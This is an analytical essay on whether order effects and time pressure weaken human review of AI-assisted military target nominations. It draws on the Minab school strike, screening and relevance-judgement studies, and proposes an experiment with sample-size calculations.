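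Time saved on gathering data could not explain the Scarlet Dragon result so easily. Replacing more than 2,000 people with 20 leaves about 1% of the staff. If 3% of the old work was analysis, the smaller cell would have had only a third of the previous analysis time, even if it spent no time gathering data. Software may have done some of the analysis, and many of the 2,000 may have had other duties. Cukor's percentages are also a rough recollection from someone who helped create the system. Still, such a large cut in staff probably means that people spent less time thinking about each target.

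Several layers of review are also good protection if their errors are independent. If each of four reviewers misses one bad target in five, all four will miss only one in 625 (0.2⁴). But if they all rely on the same record, whatever misleads the first may mislead the rest, and the failure rate could stay close to one in five. This seems to have happened at Minab. The New Indian Express reports that confidence that the site was military remained high at every stage, and Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt it.

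Civilian-harm specialists map a target's surroundings and estimate who is likely to be there, so their review might have drawn on different information. No one on Centcom's team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of staffing and partly because officials decided not to involve the team in planning. Hegseth's cuts had reduced these teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90%, and Centcom's from ten people to one. Their review had been routine in recent years but was never mandatory. The officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

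### What has changed since the strike

Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it, including problems that human reviewers may have missed. An unnamed person familiar with the work said the functions have already caught some anomalies, a claim that needs independent confirmation. If the functions work well, they will give Centcom staff a check that some of the staff wrongly thought they already had. The functions could also encourage reviewers to check less themselves.

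Centcom has since refilled a few of its civilian-harm posts, according to Straight Arrow News. In October it also held a symposium on civilian harm with technical experts and some allied militaries. Neither step shows whether a specialist must now see a target before commanders approve it.

The inquiry could settle some of these questions. Hegseth said in March that an officer from outside Centcom would lead it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Lawmakers say this officer submitted a first version in April and Centcom has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In October, unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said senior officials planned to delay its release until after the elections at the earliest. A defence bill in the House of Representatives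 would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, but the Pentagon maintains the investigation is still under way.

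## Do targeting cells meet the conditions that maximize primacy?

A targeting cell in a fast-moving war meets some of the conditions that should strengthen primacy, but probably not all of them. Its staff have to make hard judgements in little time. However, they have strong reasons to be careful, and much of their work is approving nominations one at a time, where stopping early does not favour the first entry.

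The verdicts below apply to a large American cell under the kind of pressure officials described before and during the Iran war. "Reversed" means that the opposite of the condition holds.

| Condition | Verdict | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual list | Partly met | Nominations appear on a screen, but the main display is a map | Reported; that some reviewers also use a list is an inference |
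| Long list | Partly met | There were thousands of targets in total, but the length of one reviewer's queue is unknown | Reported total; the queue is conjecture |
| Many acceptable options | Met when choosing what to strike first | Everything on the list should already have passed validation | Inference from doctrine |
| Hard judgement | Met | Reviewers may have to weigh civilian harm and political effects with incomplete intelligence | Inference from doctrine and commentary |
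| Little knowledge of the case | Partly met | Staff know targeting but may know only what the record shows about a site | Inference from the Minab reports |
| Time pressure | Met | Staff had days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets, and analysts did not finish updating records | Reported; the time per nomination is unknown |
| Load and fatigue | Unknown | There are no public figures on workload, and laboratory results point both ways | Conjecture |
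| Low motivation | Reversed, at least at first | Mistakes can kill people and end careers, though routine may dull this | Inference |

### What reviewers see

CSIS describes Maven as a single map-based interface combining all available sources. A map doesn't present nominations in order. Whatever a reviewer notices first may still have an advantage, as the snacks in the centre of the display did, but that could be a cluster of symbols or whatever is in the middle of the screen. The system probably has a list as well, since Palantir names "target management" among its functions. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the system can also adapt the display to a user's role, so some members of a cell may work from a list while others work from the map.

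A cell can divide thousands of nominations by area or type, so each person would have a much shorter queue. A long list should strengthen primacy mainly by using up time, so it adds little if the cell is already in a hurry.

Targeting cells probably have many acceptable options when they decide what to strike first. In the exercises that Probasco studied, soldiers removed unlawful targets from the list of potential targets before ranking the rest. If the filter works, every remaining target is good enough to strike, so a satisficer has no reason to read far down the list. The share of nominations that are acceptable before this filter is unknown.

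### Hard judgements and thin records

A lawful strike can still be hard to decide on. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it is a good idea, according to an essay in the online strategy publication War on the Rocks. The essay imagines a commander responsible for many deaths who is staying near an important cultural site and taking part in secret ceasefire talks. He is about to move, and nobody knows where. Striking him would be lawful but would almost certainly end the talks. No rule settles such a case, so deciding it takes the kind of mental effort that satisficers avoid.

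Other cases are harder than they look. A reviewer who trusted the record on Minab had no reason to find the case difficult, wherever it appeared in the queue.

Trained staff can know a great deal about targeting but very little about the place they are assessing, and their expertise helps little if the record leaves out what matters. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September that the person making the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the machine's recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Her testimony was a general warning, not a measurement, but it fits the Minab case. Burak Oktenli argues in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* that no step in the process there required anyone to ask whether nine-year-old data was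 still accurate.

Training may still protect people from bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the other participants in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

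The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds. The public identified 52%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The model may not fully adjust for this difference, because five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The advice also came after people had given their own answer, which seems to make them less likely to follow it when they are in a hurry.

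This experiment could not measure primacy because it had no list, but it suggests how trained people might treat a machine's ranking. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told its testing was unfinished. Members of the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. Officers with training similar to the cadets' might therefore pay more attention to a machine's ranking if they believed the system was well tested. Whether that helped or misled them would depend on the ranking's accuracy.

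### Hurry, load and fatigue

Time pressure is well documented for the days before the first strikes, when analysts ran out of time to update their records. How long reviewers spent on each nomination is much less certain. A widely used calculation in War on the Rocks, which divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes to get about 86 seconds per decision, is misleading because people worked in parallel and did some of the review before the first day.

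Future cells may have less time per decision. Probasco reports that army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work, they would have 72 seconds of staff time for each decision (20 × 3,600 / 1,000). The 1,000-decision figure is a goal and does not describe how cells worked in the Iran war.

Oktenli argues that shortening the targeting cycle to seconds removed the time when someone would have checked the data on Minab. He quotes Admiral Cooper's remark that AI tools reduce some processes from hours or days to seconds, but Cooper was describing the tools, not how long a person spends on a target.

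Citing a 2024 Washington Post article, Kahn and colleagues also write that reports of Israeli officers having only seconds to review Lavender's suggestions were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Both accounts could be partly true, because a commander who accepts lower confidence gets more names, which leaves less time to review each one. The table's verdict on time pressure therefore relies on the American accounts, not the 20-second figure from Gaza.

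Load and fatigue are harder to judge. Long shifts are likely in a war, but there are no public figures on their length or on how many nominations one person handles. Mysyshyn raised the possibility of one person supervising several AI systems, which would be a heavy load if cells work that way. Even with good workload figures, we would not know whether load and fatigue strengthen or weaken primacy, because the laboratory experiments left that open.

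### Reasons to be careful

Commanders who get a strike wrong risk their careers and possibly their liberty, as War on the Rocks points out, so they should be less tempted to satisfice than survey respondents or voters. Accountability reduced impression primacy in the laboratory, though it might affect primacy among options differently.

These incentives may be weaker for junior staff. An analyst who approves a machine's label is several steps away from the strike and may expect someone else to catch a mistake, although this is conjecture. Accountability also depends on people expecting to have to explain their decisions, and two other witnesses at the September hearing gave reasons to doubt that they would. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that AI can make it hard to tell whether a human exercised meaningful judgement before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies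 military ethics, said it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation.

Reviewing a high volume of targets could also turn serious work into routine. Breast screening is similar in that specialists examine X-rays from one woman after another, and missing a cancer can be fatal. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for an English trial, describes the work as highly skilled and pressurised, but also repetitive and often unchallenging. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used data from that trial and found that specialists detected cancer just as often late in a session as at the start, even after 200 women. People can evidently stay careful during repetitive work when the stakes are high. But these specialists chose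 their own pace and breaks, which target reviewers in a hurry may not be able to do.

### Choosing what to strike first

When there are more targets than weapons, reviewers have to choose among the targets. In Military Times' *Defense startup’s AI aims to make every munition count* (2026), Andy Markoff, who served with the US Marines in Mosul in 2016, recalls having thousands of potential targets and few weapons, and constantly having to calculate whether a target was worth striking.

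Choosing several targets from a list resembles the 1984 survey, in which people chose three of thirteen qualities from a card. Suppose a cell can strike 50 of 200 validated targets, and a hurried planner finds them all acceptable and takes the first 50. Moving a target from 30th place to first would make no difference, but moving it from 60th to 40th would get it struck. Primacy would then appear as a sharp drop in the chance of selection after 50th place, with no added advantage for being first.

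Scarcity also gives people a reason not to settle for the first acceptable target. Markoff sometimes held a weapon back for a target that might become active later. Someone who thinks this way compares each target with the alternatives, including some that aren't on the list yet. In the stopping model, such a person has a high standard, which weakens primacy.

Software may also do the choosing. Markoff now runs a company whose program, Omega, plans the sequence of strikes over a month or two and gives commanders options with their pros and cons. If staff only approve or adjust the plan, they are again making a yes-or-no judgement. War on the Rocks describes a related "triage trap", in which AI determines which options a commander sees. This is not a primacy effect, because the commander cannot choose a target that the software leaves out, however carefully they read.

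### Approving nominations one at a time

A reviewer who judges every nomination in the queue against a fixed standard should approve equally good nominations at the same rate wherever they appear. Position can matter only if the reviewer's checking becomes more or less thorough along the way, or if the standard shifts.

If reviewers check less thoroughly as they move down the queue, nominations at the end could benefit. Suppose that a quarter of nominations are bad and that reviewers approve all the good ones. They catch 90% of the bad ones at the top of the queue but only 60% at the bottom. They will then approve 77.5% of nominations at the top and 85% at the bottom, a recency effect of 7.5 points, because they approve any nomination in which they notice no fault. If they instead rejected whatever they had not checked properly, nominations at the top would benefit.

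Breast-screening specialists' yes-or-no decisions changed as they worked through a real queue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the decisions of 360 specialists on X-rays from more than a million women, with a median of 36 seconds spent on each woman. The specialists recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session, 3.99% by the 40th woman and 3.24% by the 200th. They found just as many cancers as they went on, so the drop came mainly from fewer false alarms, which suggests that their standard for recalling someone had risen. Differences between the women are unlikely to explain the drop, because in one arm of the trial two specialists saw the same women in opposite orders and both recalled fewer as they went on.

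The implications for target review depend on which decision resembles a recall. If approving a target does, reviewers would approve fewer nominations as they went on, which is a primacy effect. But nearly all the women were healthy, so the specialists were giving the most common answer more often as they went on. In target review that answer may be approval, with bad nominations as the rare cases to catch. The same tendency would then favour later nominations. Choosing between these predictions is conjecture without figures on how many nominations cells approve.

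Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, had assessors judge web pages one at a time for relevance to a topic, with about 200 pages per topic. They collected eight judgements for each of 32,375 topic-page pairs. Four came from assessors who saw the pages in a machine-made order, with those likeliest to be relevant first, and four from assessors who saw them in random order. The machine-made order tended to make assessors favour pages that many search engines had ranked highly. This could be an effect of position, but the assessors may also have noticed that the early pages were better and deferred to the ranking. In target review, the equivalent would be extra approvals for nominations that several algorithms agreed on.

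The first few entries can also affect the standard used to judge the rest. Sakai and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Scholer and others, in which the relevance of the first 20 documents influenced how people rated the next 28. They also describe a 1988 experiment by Eisenberg and Barry, in which people who saw the most relevant documents first underrated them, perhaps because they were saving the highest scores for later. This works against primacy, but participants used a seven-point scale, so it might happen in a cell that gives nominations a priority score but is less likely in one that only approves or rejects them.

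### When reviewers approve everything

The most severe pressure does not necessarily produce the strongest primacy effect. The approval rates in the table below are invented. The number of bad nominations that reviewers catch follows from those rates if we assume that a quarter of the nominations at each end of the queue are bad and that reviewers approve every good one.

| Invented figures | Approved at the top | Approved at the bottom | Primacy gap | Bad nominations caught |
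|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried reviewers | 80% | 76% | 4 points | 88% |
| Hurried reviewers | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 40% |
| Reviewers who accept almost everything | 99% | 99% | 0 points | 4% |

From the first row to the second, haste increases primacy and makes the review worse. From the second to the third, the review gets much worse, but the advantage of a high position disappears. Shuffling the queue could help the hurried reviewers by spreading that advantage evenly, but it would not help the third group.

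Sakai and colleagues describe another experiment with a hint of this rise and fall. In 2004, Huang and Wang had people judge between 5 and 75 documents. They found no order effect with 5 documents or with 75, and suggested that the longest task had tired people so much that they answered without much thought. But the experiment used only one search topic, and the fatigue explanation was a conjecture.

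A run of approvals like the artillery targeter's could come from any row of the table. In airport security, supervisors routinely add simulated threats to the X-ray images of baggage, according to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, and can count how many the screeners detect. A targeting cell could use false nominations in the same way to measure how many bad ones it would catch, provided it could reliably withdraw them before anyone could act on them.

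### An experiment with trained reviewers

A decisive experiment would vary position, displayed rank and time separately, and use nominations whose right answers are known. The researchers could invent 150 nominations and plant a fault in half of them, such as a recent image that contradicts the record. Each trained reviewer would work through five queues of 30, similar in size to a screening batch of 30 to 50 women.

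A computer would shuffle each queue, and the researchers would tell reviewers that the order was random. For every reviewer who saw a queue in one order, another would see it in reverse, as in the screening trial. Each nomination would also have a machine rank, high for some reviewers and low for others regardless of its position. Good nominations should get high ranks more often than bad ones, because reviewers would soon ignore ranks that were unrelated to quality.

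Half of the reviewers would have 30 seconds per nomination and the other half three minutes. It would be better to keep each reviewer on the same limit throughout, because people in an earlier experiment kept working quickly after the timers were gone. The limit should apply to each nomination rather than the whole queue, so that everyone reaches the end. Otherwise the result would depend on what happens to unread entries.

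Reviewers would first approve or reject each nomination and then choose ten from each queue to strike first, so the researchers could compare approving and choosing in the same people. They should count approvals of good and bad nominations separately. If reviewers approved more of both kinds at the top of the queue, they were probably applying a more lenient standard there. If they approved more bad nominations but fewer good ones, they were probably checking less well.

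The main comparison has four cells, made up of top or bottom position under a short or long time limit. If every decision were independent, the number needed in each cell would be:

decisions per cell = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the approval rate and *d* is the amplification to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With an approval rate near 50% and an amplification of 5 percentage points, each cell needs about 3,100 decisions, for a total of roughly 12,500. By comparison, the cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment completed 2,360 identification tasks in all. Detecting an amplification of 10 points would take a quarter as many decisions as detecting one of 5 points.

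If the first ten places in each queue count as the top and the last ten as the bottom, each reviewer contributes 50 decisions to both. About 125 reviewers would then be enough if their decisions were independent. But one person's decisions are not independent, because someone who favours the top of one queue will probably favour the top of the next. If reviewers' true gaps vary around the average with a standard deviation *g*, and each makes *k* decisions at each end, the requirement becomes:

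reviewers per time limit = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2*g*² + 1/*k*) / *d*²

With *g* at 10 points and *k* at 50, this gives about 125 reviewers per time limit, or 250 in all. Giving each reviewer more queues would help less and less, because it doesn't reduce the differences between reviewers.

The most important question is whether haste makes reviewers miss more bad nominations at one end of the queue. Only the decisions about bad nominations can answer it, and these are half of the total, so *k* falls to 25 and the number of reviewers needed rises to about 375. Including so many bad nominations could also make reviewers more vigilant than they are at work, since people tend to stop searching sooner when what they are looking for is rare. If only one nomination in ten were bad, the test would be more realistic but would need nearly 1,400 reviewers.

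That may be more trained reviewers than any armed force could spare, so a first experiment would probably have to use an unrealistic share of bad nominations or test only for a large amplification of primacy. It could take place during a military exercise such as those in the Scarlet Dragon series, which already progresses from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. A cell could then review invented nominations with its usual software and colleagues without putting anyone at risk.
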